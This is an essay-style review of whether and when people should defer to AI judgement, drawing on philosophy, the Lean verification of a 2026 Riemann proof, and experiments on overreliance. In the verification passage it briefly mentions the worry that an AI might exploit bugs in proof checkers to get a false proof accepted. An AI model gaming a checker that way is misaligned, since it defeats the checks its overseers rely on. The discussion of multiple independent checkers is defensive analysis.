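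A defender of preemption could accept all this and say that the AI isn't an authority on that tenth. That seems right, but then she has to keep judging where its authority ends. The calculation also covers only one person, so it leaves out what happens if millions of people share the AI's mistakes.

### Can an AI be an authority at all?

On the standard definition, an epistemic authority knows or understands more than the people who rely on it. Language models may not know anything, since it is disputed whether they have beliefs. The philosopher Rico Hauswald addressed this problem in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). According to Mizrahi's *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (2025), Hauswald saw three options: deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or change the definition. He chose the third. On his account, people defer to a model when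 they treat its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. The outputs are suitable for this if they are reliably related to what is true.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that this definition covers far too much. A tree's rings reliably show its age, so they would count as an authority too. Zagzebski might accept this, since she already includes thermometers. Bell would rather leave the definition alone and treat an AI as if it were a human witness whenever the comparison helps. For example, a person choosing between two AI systems could ask what she would ask about two rival experts, such as what their track records are and whether anyone has an interest in the answer. For someone deciding whether to follow advice, this seems more useful than settling whether the source counts as an authority.

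Mizrahi has two objections of his own. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines," a phrase that draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth. Hauswald asks, in the title of a reply listed by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. This is a good question, because sailors were right to rely on barometers, which have no concern for the truth either.

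Mizrahi's second objection is that a model can't take responsibility for its output. Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argues similarly that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only where someone accepts responsibility for them. This seems too strong as a claim about evidence, since an accurate forecast is useful even if nobody takes responsibility for it. But responsibility affects whether advice stays accurate. A surgeon who may have to answer for a bad recommendation has a reason to check it, and a patient she harms has someone to complain to.

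Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems can't be genuine experts, however accurate their predictions, and can have only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

### Lange's alternative to preemption

Lange thinks some AI systems could qualify as authorities, but he rejects "AI preemptionism", his term for applying preemption to them. He grants that the view has more appeal for AI than for human experts, because a system built for a narrow task doesn't get tired and may improve faster than a person can. He also says that AI systems operate without social or economic pressures, but this is hard to accept for commercial assistants, whose makers compete for users.

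He then takes three familiar objections to preemption and argues that AI makes each of them worse.

First, an authority may not know something the layperson knows. A patient might lay floor tiles for a living and never have mentioned it to the AI assistant. With a human doctor, she might wonder whether the doctor knew this, but an AI system's record of success can lead her to assume it has already taken everything into account.

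The second is that people can become stuck inside a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Members of a human community can sometimes spot a leader's bias or inconsistency, but an AI system can also influence what its users see, so they may never come across the evidence that would make them doubt it.

The last objection is that preemption cuts people off from their own grounds for belief. Lange's example is a doctor who adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it relied on. If she also sets aside her own medical reasoning, she does not understand why the diagnosis is true.

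Lange instead proposes a total-evidence view, on which the AI's output counts heavily but the user's own reasons still count. The resulting rule is that a user should withhold or reconsider deference if the question lies outside the area where the system has been validated, if there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if the user has reasons the system plausibly didn't consider. Otherwise she should defer.

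The last of these grounds covers the patient who lays tiles. She can tell the assistant about her work and ask again, or weigh the new fact herself. Lange says keeping people involved in this way helps experts retain their skills. The need for somebody to notice when one of the four grounds applies is also a reason for human oversight, separate from ethics or politics.

For a user with no special knowledge and no sign of trouble, however, Lange's rule has the same result as preemption. It also mostly determines whether to defer, rather than how to weigh evidence. In the two-judge example, the person is less reliable than the AI and may have no new evidence, so under the rule she should defer. But the rule doesn't include the drop in her confidence in the AI's answer, from 90% to 79%, that her disagreement should cause. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*,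 argues that preemption also goes wrong when the person and the authority already agree. The calculation shows one way this can happen, since she ignores a good reason to be more confident.

Lange thinks few current systems would easily meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice trouble. He says medical imaging systems can come close if they have been through rigorous clinical testing and let doctors question odd results. A general assistant answering questions about health, law and marriage in one conversation is much further from meeting the standard.

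### Freeing laypeople from experts

Deferring to an AI could also make people less dependent on other authorities, as the economist Lionel Page argues in *Power to the laypeople!* (2026). He says experts have "intellectual market power," meaning they can gain attention and status partly because their audience finds it hard to judge their claims or compare them with rival ones.

His main example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who became famous in 2020 for saying that the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was a remedy for COVID-19. Raoult's first study didn't assign treatment at random, and its final analysis excluded several treated patients who had poor outcomes. The paper was later retracted. His second study reported on 80 treated patients with no control group. When questioned, Raoult often pointed to his status as a doctor and scientist, and hardly anyone watching at home could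 have checked his work.

Page thinks AI changes this because anyone with a phone can now ask what the evidence shows and get an answer in plain language. When he asked ChatGPT about hydroxychloroquine, he got a clear summary of the research. This could matter most to people who can't afford a second opinion or don't have a doctor in the family.

The example is easier than the problem people faced at the time. By 2026, researchers had run large trials of the drug and written extensively about them. In March 2020 there was little evidence for any assistant to summarise, and much of the discussion was about Raoult's own claims. Page also accepts that models aren't politically neutral, and can lean left on economic questions and liberal on cultural ones. This could make them better at catching some experts' errors than others'.

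A layperson who couldn't evaluate Raoult's studies probably can't evaluate the assistant's summary of them either. She is better off consulting both experts and the assistant, because when they disagree, she knows something needs checking. If she stops listening to experts altogether, the market power Page describes passes to the company that runs the assistant.

### Opaque systems that show no sign of failure

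A human expert facing a question beyond her knowledge may hesitate, contradict herself or ask a colleague. Lange says AI systems lack these warning signs. That is too broad a claim about today's assistants, which often express doubt and give reasons. But a warning helps only if it appears more often when the answer is wrong. If an assistant suggests seeing a doctor after every medical answer, the suggestion doesn't help the patient tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

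The usual reply is that people can know a source is reliable without understanding how it works. Few patients can follow a radiologist's reasoning, and hardly anyone who relies on a thermometer could explain how it works. Marchal and colleagues similarly argue that AI systems don't need to understand the truth as long as they reliably track it, but still want systems to show their competence and make it possible to prove their answers wrong.

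The argument for deferring to a better judge works well where someone can compare many of the judge's answers with what later turned out to be true. For example, a hospital can check an imaging system's readings against biopsies. The argument works less well for a question such as whether to leave a job or a husband, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

An AI with a good average record can still be much less reliable on some kinds of question. The AI in the earlier example was right 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on one tenth of the questions. A user who knew only the average would trust it far too much on that tenth. So opacity doesn't make deference wrong, but people need to know how reliable a system is on the kind of question they are asking.

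### Moral questions

Many people who would defer to a doctor about a knee injury would feel uneasy deferring to anyone about whether abortion is wrong. Philosophers call deferring to someone else's moral judgment "moral deference", and they disagree about whether the unease is justified.

Alison Hills, in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), describes a woman named Eleanor who has always enjoyed meat. Eleanor realises that eating it raises moral issues, but instead of thinking about them she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know this. But Eleanor doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain her view to others or easily apply it to a new case, such as eating oysters. If she gives up meat only because of what her friend said, she also isn't responding to the reasons that make it wrong.

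Sarah McGrath raises a different doubt in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). We can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rains, but we have no such independent check on who is good at moral judgement. To test a supposed moral expert, we have to compare her answers with moral views we already hold.

David Enoch defends moral deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose you have to decide whether to support a war, and you have good reason to think that a friend judges such matters better than you do. If you follow your own judgement, you knowingly take a greater risk of supporting something unjust. Enoch agrees that moral understanding is valuable, but argues that it would be self-indulgent to put other people at greater risk so that you could work the answer out for yourself.

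This is a good answer to Hills when the stakes for others are high and a decision can't wait. Eleanor can also defer now and keep thinking, which would protect animals in the meantime and might help her understand later. Enoch's argument doesn't answer McGrath's doubt so easily, because it assumes the friend is already known to be the better judge. You may have seen over many years that you kept coming to agree with your friend. The same pattern with an assistant you consult every day might mean only that it had influenced you.

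Baril has a similar reservation about Zagzebski, who extends authority to moral and religious belief. If the test is whether a belief survives a person's own reflection, some people may do best by working out moral and religious questions for themselves, because understanding one's reasons is part of living well.

Most moral questions that people bring to an assistant also contain factual ones. Someone deciding whether to move her father into a care home may need to know how quickly dementia progresses. She can defer on that question and still judge for herself what she owes him. Experiments have tested how far people follow AI advice on moral dilemmas, but they can't settle whether people should follow it.

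### Being right and being in charge

In politics, the step from knowing better to having authority is harder to defend. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), calls it the "expert/boss fallacy." His reply to someone who claims the right to rule because they know more is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A neighbour who knows more about nutrition than you do may give excellent advice about what to eat, but she has no right to decide it for you.

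Estlund argues that democratic procedures have authority partly because they tend to make better decisions than chance would. But he also thinks the justification for political power has to be acceptable to all reasonable points of view, because that power is used on people who disagree with it. Even if some people know best, others can reasonably reject any particular claim about who those people are. The same would apply to an AI system, since citizens could reasonably disagree about whether its record on budgets or crime showed good judgement or only agreement with the people who tested it.

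Critics of Raz have made related points. *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (Rondel, 2012) argues that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain their authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* also rejects the normal justification thesis as a test of a democratic government's legitimacy. Raz acknowledged in the abstract of *The Problem of Authority* that his account might seem too thin, but he defended a modified version.

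A defender of deference can reply that voters may choose to hand over some decisions. Many countries let central banks set interest rates because they expect the banks to do it better than elected politicians. If a legislature openly gave an AI system a similar role, the system's authority would come from the legislature's decision as well as from the system's accuracy. This seems to answer Estlund, provided the legislature can still take the role back and knows enough to tell when it should.

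Consent is harder to find in a handover that nobody voted for. People could be said to agree to an assistant's authority by continuing to use it, much as John Locke thought people could tacitly consent to a government. David Hume objected that most people can't afford to leave the country where they were born. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship against his will, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he could only leave by jumping into the sea. A patient who can switch to another assistant or ask a surgeon is free to stop relying on the first assistant. But if her clinic and her insurer both follow the same system, she is in much the same position as the man on the ship, even if the system is usually right.

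## The view that people and institutions will keep the last word

Some writers think AI systems won't get the last word, however capable they become, because organisations change slowly and many people inside them can object. Before a clinic could book operations on an AI assistant's recommendation alone, for example, someone would have to rewrite its contracts, retrain its staff and persuade its lawyers. The best-known defenders of this view expect AI to keep improving quickly.

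### Organisations change slowly

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. A new AI method has little effect until companies build products with it, people learn to use them and organisations rearrange their work, and each stage can go only so fast. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades. They think people and organisations will mostly stay in control, and that a growing share of people's work will consist of controlling AI.

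In slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan compares this to factories switching to electricity. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor.

Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They say many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model doesn't change who may sign a prescription. They point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

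Their evidence that adoption is slow is now dated. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They also note that nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. ChatGPT has grown enormously since then, though a large number of users is weak evidence of how much they have changed the way they work.

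The argument is much stronger for institutions than for individuals. It gives good reasons to doubt that the knee patient's clinic and insurer will soon hand her treatment over to an assistant. But no contract or regulation slows the patient herself, who can make the assistant the final authority over her own beliefs in one evening by not asking anyone else.

Slow change may also only postpone the outcome. The loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe is also gradual, and a hospital could take thirty years to stop checking its software and still end up relying on it unchecked. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that thirty years gives people many chances to intervene. They don't claim to see further ahead than that, and they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

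The position had changed somewhat by November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But they criticise people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They think institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform to keep doing their job. The position is therefore partly a recommendation, since it doesn't imply that courts and hospitals will keep their powers without reform.

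They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks, where it is easy to tell whether an answer is right, and on open-ended ones. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program can mark, but no program can do this for research ideas. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. If the gap lasts, people will have a good reason to keep making open-ended decisions themselves. But they may not, because people can rely on an assistant even for things it isn't good at.

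### Somebody has to answer for the decision

A surgeon who operates on the wrong knee can lose her licence and be sued, and neither can happen to an AI assistant. As long as the law holds her responsible, she has a reason to look at the scan herself. Narayanan and Kapoor think malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices will keep most doctors from leaving their decisions to a chatbot. They add that doctors know the difference between having software type up their notes and having it choose a treatment.

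Courts have so far refused to let people pass responsibility to a machine. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. In 2024 Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger the chatbot had misinformed about fares.

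Professions have also kept employing people as they adopted AI. The Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models in 2025 and had hired more radiologists, according to Prospect magazine. On government, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that even AI with human-level general intelligence would not make a truly "post-human bureaucracy" possible.

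Liability makes somebody answer for a decision, but it doesn't ensure that she thinks about it and can even discourage her from doing so. If a surgeon were no more accurate than the person in the earlier two-judge example and overruled the AI every time they disagreed, she would be wrong in 27 of 34 such cases, and in each one a patient's lawyer could ask why she had ignored the software. She may be safest signing whatever it recommends. Human oversight often fails in roughly this way, so counting radiologists doesn't show how many still form their own opinion.

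### People are not easily fooled

Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, thinks people are far less gullible than most writers on propaganda and advertising assume. In 2010 he and several colleagues, including the anthropologist Dan Sperber, introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people guard against false information. People compare a claim with what they already believe and judge whether the arguments for it are any good. They also consider whether the speaker has been right before and whether the speaker stands to gain from being believed.

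In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that people make more mistakes by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice. In experiments where people estimate a quantity, see another person's estimate and can then revise their own, they typically move only about a third of the way towards the other person's. Mercier also argues that people often profess strange beliefs without acting on them. In 2016, many Americans said they believed a rumour about child abuse at a Washington pizzeria. One man went there with a gun and a few others left bad reviews, but almost everyone else did nothing.

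Early experiments with algorithms seemed to support him. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. Participants could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to a statistical model's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecasts.

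Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found almost the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. Professional forecasters working in national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

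Both results can be true, because most of Logg's participants had not watched the algorithm fail. This should worry anyone counting on vigilance. The knee patient will notice if an assistant gets her street name wrong, but she may never find out that it was wrong about her cartilage, so that error won't reduce her trust. In a 2018 follow-up, Dietvorst and his colleagues also found that people became much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. People who argue an assistant into revising its answer have much the same feeling of control.

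Work on language models suggests that people respond to reasons as Mercier expects but are poor at telling when a model is wrong. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. GPT-4 gave them evidence against the theory, and their belief in it fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

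### A source with no beliefs

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) offers a possible explanation for these mistakes. People commonly treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility. This usually works with other people, and listeners gradually learn to discount a speaker who is confident and wrong. But a language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right.

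Quattrociocchi and colleagues go much further and say a language model isn't the kind of thing that could deserve trust, because it has no beliefs. They describe its writing as a walk through a network of words and word fragments, in which training on text has set the probability of each next step. In their account, true and false sentences are different paths through the network, and nothing inside the model marks which are true. A person, by contrast, can test a claim against the world, doubt it and take it back. They use "Epistemia" to describe what happens when plausible language replaces this kind of evaluation, so that a user feels she knows something without having judged it.

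On this view, an AI system can't be an epistemic authority, and anyone who treats it as one misunderstands what it is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues think treating it as one would be harmful even if every answer were true, because the user still wouldn't have evaluated anything. That standard seems too demanding. A patient who takes a radiologist's word for what a scan shows hasn't evaluated the scan either, and she is usually right to trust the radiologist.

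Their claim that language models have no internal signal of confidence also looks too strong. Steyvers and colleagues found that the probabilities models assigned to their own answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than users could. When the researchers reworded the models' explanations to reflect those probabilities, users became better at telling which answers to trust.

People may obey a model whether or not it has beliefs. Drivers have followed sat-navs, which have no beliefs, into rivers. The definition of final authority depends only on what people do with a source's verdict, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect users to accept fluent answers without judging them. If they are right about what language models are, that is a reason to worry more about deference.

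They concede that outside mechanisms can keep a model's output tied to the truth. Mathematicians have built one, and in November 2026 they used it on the most famous open problem in their field.

### How mathematicians came to accept the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points at which a particular function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had discovered while working with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another problem of this rank by the end of the year.

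Alpöge released a proof written as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Nobody could have read this one in a day, or probably in a lifetime, yet a day later the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for certifying it.

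They began with the statement, because a computer can confirm that a proof establishes a certain sentence but can't tell whether that sentence means what the author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and a person who knows the real theorem has to spot the problem. In the Riemann case, Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had carefully examined.

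The code also had to compile, meaning Lean had to process all of it without errors. Dozens of people reported that it did, including Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists all 175,187 modules as passing.

Then volunteers made sure that Alpöge's code proved the right theorem. They put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that it exactly matched the theorem at the end of his proof.

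Finally, they exported the proof as plain data, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could do nothing, and ran it through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. One checker took less than 28 minutes. Joachim Breitner, who wrote another, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) why a single checker isn't enough. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Breitner has not seen an AI try this without being asked to. His checker comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a false proof.

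Claude had no say in how the proof was judged. The statement was in Mathlib before the proof existed, other people had written the checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer could run them again. If a single necessary step had been invalid, the checkers would have rejected the proof, however persuasively Claude could have defended it. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls this a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. Sutherland used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to run his checks, but the checkers produced the verdicts, and other people got the same results.

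When mathematicians accepted a proof that none of them had read, they deferred to fairly small programs that people can inspect, compare and replace. De Toffoli and Duede say in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that this one doesn't. Their complaint resembles Hills's about Eleanor, who knew that eating meat was wrong but not why. The complaint is about what mathematics is for, and gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean and Mathlib communities also look forward to people explaining the proof's new ideas.

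Even in mathematics, the human part of the check is weaker when the statement is long. Xena discusses an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines, many of them also written by AI. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups on the list. The post says the best evidence that the statement is right is that the AI managed to prove it. People who accept that evidence have begun to rely on the AI to confirm the statement, which is the part of the check that only they could do.

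Readers can also assume that someone has done a check when nobody has. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 of those cases, the code didn't include the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

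### Questions that have no checker

The knee patient can't use Lean to check an answer to her question. She would first have to state exactly what makes an answer right. That might be having less pain next year, being able to kneel to lay tiles, or not missing a month's wages, and another sensible patient with the same scan could choose differently. There are also no agreed rules for getting from the scan to a decision, so no program can find the step where the reasoning goes wrong.

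Clinical trials can help with the factual part of her question by comparing how much pain patients have a year after surgery and a year after physiotherapy. But a trial gives an average for its patients, and she will only find out how one of the two treatments works for her.

Public policy has the same difficulty. If a legislature asks an AI whether to raise the retirement age, economists can eventually check its forecast of the savings, but not whether the change is fair to bricklayers, whose bodies wear out sooner than those of office workers. Voters can vote the government out over it, and a court may strike the law down. These ways of overruling a decision keep the last word with people, but they don't prove that the decision was wrong. They also work only if enough people disagree with the AI and care enough to act.

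Williams suggests that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond subjects like mathematics and programming, so an AI could solve the hardest problems there and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yet a couple planning a wedding may well have read that the same AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and trust its advice about the guest list for that reason. The experts who rejected the AI-written research papers knew the field well, and it was their job to turn down weak work. Someone asking an AI about her marriage at five in the morning has no such reviewers. She can easily ask a second assistant, but that is a weak check, much like asking another language model whether the Riemann proof looks convincing.

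## Do people stop judging for themselves when an AI answers?

Researchers can't tell from chat logs whether people stop judging for themselves because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes, the logs mostly leave out what people believe and what they go on to do. Several teams have therefore run experiments in which they secretly make an AI give wrong answers. These experiments can detect overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong and you could have done better yourself.

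### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shane Frederick published the Cognitive Reflection Test in 2005 to measure whether people stop to question the first answer that comes to mind. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents. Many people immediately think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

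Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven puzzles of this kind to 1,372 people over three studies. In the first study, 121 participants worked alone and 238 had an on-screen chatbot, built on GPT-4o, that they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation either way.

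Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. They consulted it on 53% of the puzzles for which it had a wrong answer, so they repeated its mistake on about 42% of those puzzles.

The table shows how many puzzles participants got right. The chatbot columns include puzzles on which they could have consulted it but didn't.

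| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| **Third study, no pay or feedback** | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| **Third study, pay and feedback** | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender," meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They count every wrong answer that a participant took from the chatbot as surrender, which probably overstates how often it happened. The planted answer was the one that tempts people who work alone, so a participant could think about the puzzle, make the same mistake and agree with the chatbot. In the first study, participants repeated the chatbot's mistake on 42% of the puzzles, but a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by only 14 percentage points, so most of those mistakes would probably have happened anyway.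 The drop still shows that some people gave up answers they could have got right.

People with the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at an average of 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence didn't fall significantly among those who happened to get more wrong answers.

Participants who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its advice when it was wrong. Those who did well on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, got more puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong. They seem to have done better partly by consulting it less, since they weren't reliably better at rejecting its advice once they had it. In the second study, which gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle, neither trait predicted who would follow the advice,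 but trust in AI still did. The time limit made people less accurate but didn't clearly change how well they told good advice from bad.

The third study tested pay and feedback as a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance at a $20 prize for each right answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20% in the group without pay or feedback, but they still accepted more than half of it. A chatbot that gave wrong answers also lowered their accuracy more, by 19 points instead of 12, because they would have got more puzzles right on their own. Since Shaw and Nave tested pay and feedback together, the study can't show which of the two helped.

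These results mostly support the view that people let an AI judge for them by default. They also suggest that the habit can change, since people rejected wrong advice twice as often when given 20 cents and a quick correction.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave didn't measure whether people would rather give no answer. This matters outside the laboratory because a patient who realises she doesn't know whether she needs surgery has a reason to ask a surgeon.

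*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this question with 3,132 people. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that people rarely write about online because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

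When nothing was at stake, people without the AI declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. People who could consult it declined between 1% and 6%. They answered more questions but got only 9% right, compared with 28% for those without the AI, so some of them must have abandoned answers that would have been correct. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

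A guess costs nothing if nobody penalises mistakes. Three of the experiments therefore also included groups who earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the experiment that reminded people of these stakes before every question and let them choose whether to consult the AI, the results were:

| | Declined to answer | Answered correctly |
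|---|---|---|
| **No AI, no money at stake** | 32% | 28% |
| **No AI, money at stake** | 41% | 27% |
| **AI available, no money at stake** | 2% | 11% |
| **AI available, money at stake** | 8% | 16% |

With money at stake, people consulted the AI on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. The stakes restored less than a third of the lost accuracy and very little of the willingness to decline questions. By these figures, people with the AI lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, while people without it lost about three cents and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

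In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as a summary often does above search results. The outcome was similar. With money at stake, people who saw the AI's answers declined to answer 7% of the questions, compared with 39% for those who didn't.

Marcoccia and colleagues point out that the usual reluctance to take advice, which Mercier cites as a reason to think people are hard to fool, didn't protect these participants. But it is easy to defer to an AI on film trivia, because few people have a firm view on details like the colour of a cartoon turtle. Nobody had warned the participants that this AI was almost always wrong. They may have expected it to be as good as the assistants they already used, and several stronger models did get most of the questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to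 the same degree when the AI is usually correct.

### Moral advice and the reasons for it

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tried to separate deference from persuasion using everyday dilemmas. In one, a person has agreed to sell his uncle an old laptop for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice written by GPT-4o that favoured either the selfish option or the generous one. Some believed it came from ChatGPT, and others from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. The supposed source made no detectable difference to this effect, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

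In the second study, 490 people first talked to a chatbot called AdviceAI, set up to give either useful advice or nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone with lazy teammates. Everyone then read sensible-sounding advice, again either selfish or generous, about a dilemma. People who had just seen the nonsense trusted AdviceAI much less, but the researchers found no evidence that its advice influenced them less.

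The third study varied the reasons given for a recommendation to take the selfish option, which all 663 participants read. One group got sensible reasons, another a plain restatement of the situation, and a third absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people about seven points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons had no detectably greater effect. Absurd reasons moved people about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues hadn't predicted that reversal and treat it cautiously. They conclude that people defer to moral advice if it "seems good enough," and stop if something is obviously wrong with it.

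This conclusion may go too far. Everyone already knows why a person might prefer $300 to $200, and the version without reasons mentioned both prices. The sensible reasons may have added nothing because participants had already thought of them. A dilemma in which the best reason is new to the reader would be a better test.

The second study is a problem for those who think people should defer to a better judge. Their argument depends on people paying attention to a judge's record, and these participants had just seen a terrible record. The third study gives some support to Mercier, since people did notice absurd reasons, but this protects them only from advice that is obviously bad.

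People's stated distrust of AI isn't much protection either. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice.

### Doctors and patients

Doctors are better placed than most people to catch an AI's mistakes in their own field, but they still risk automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and check less. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* examines whether this bias affects doctors who are trained in AI and choose when to use it.

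NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious clinical errors. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, the first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 14 points lower. The second group was also 18 points less likely to put the right diagnosis first.

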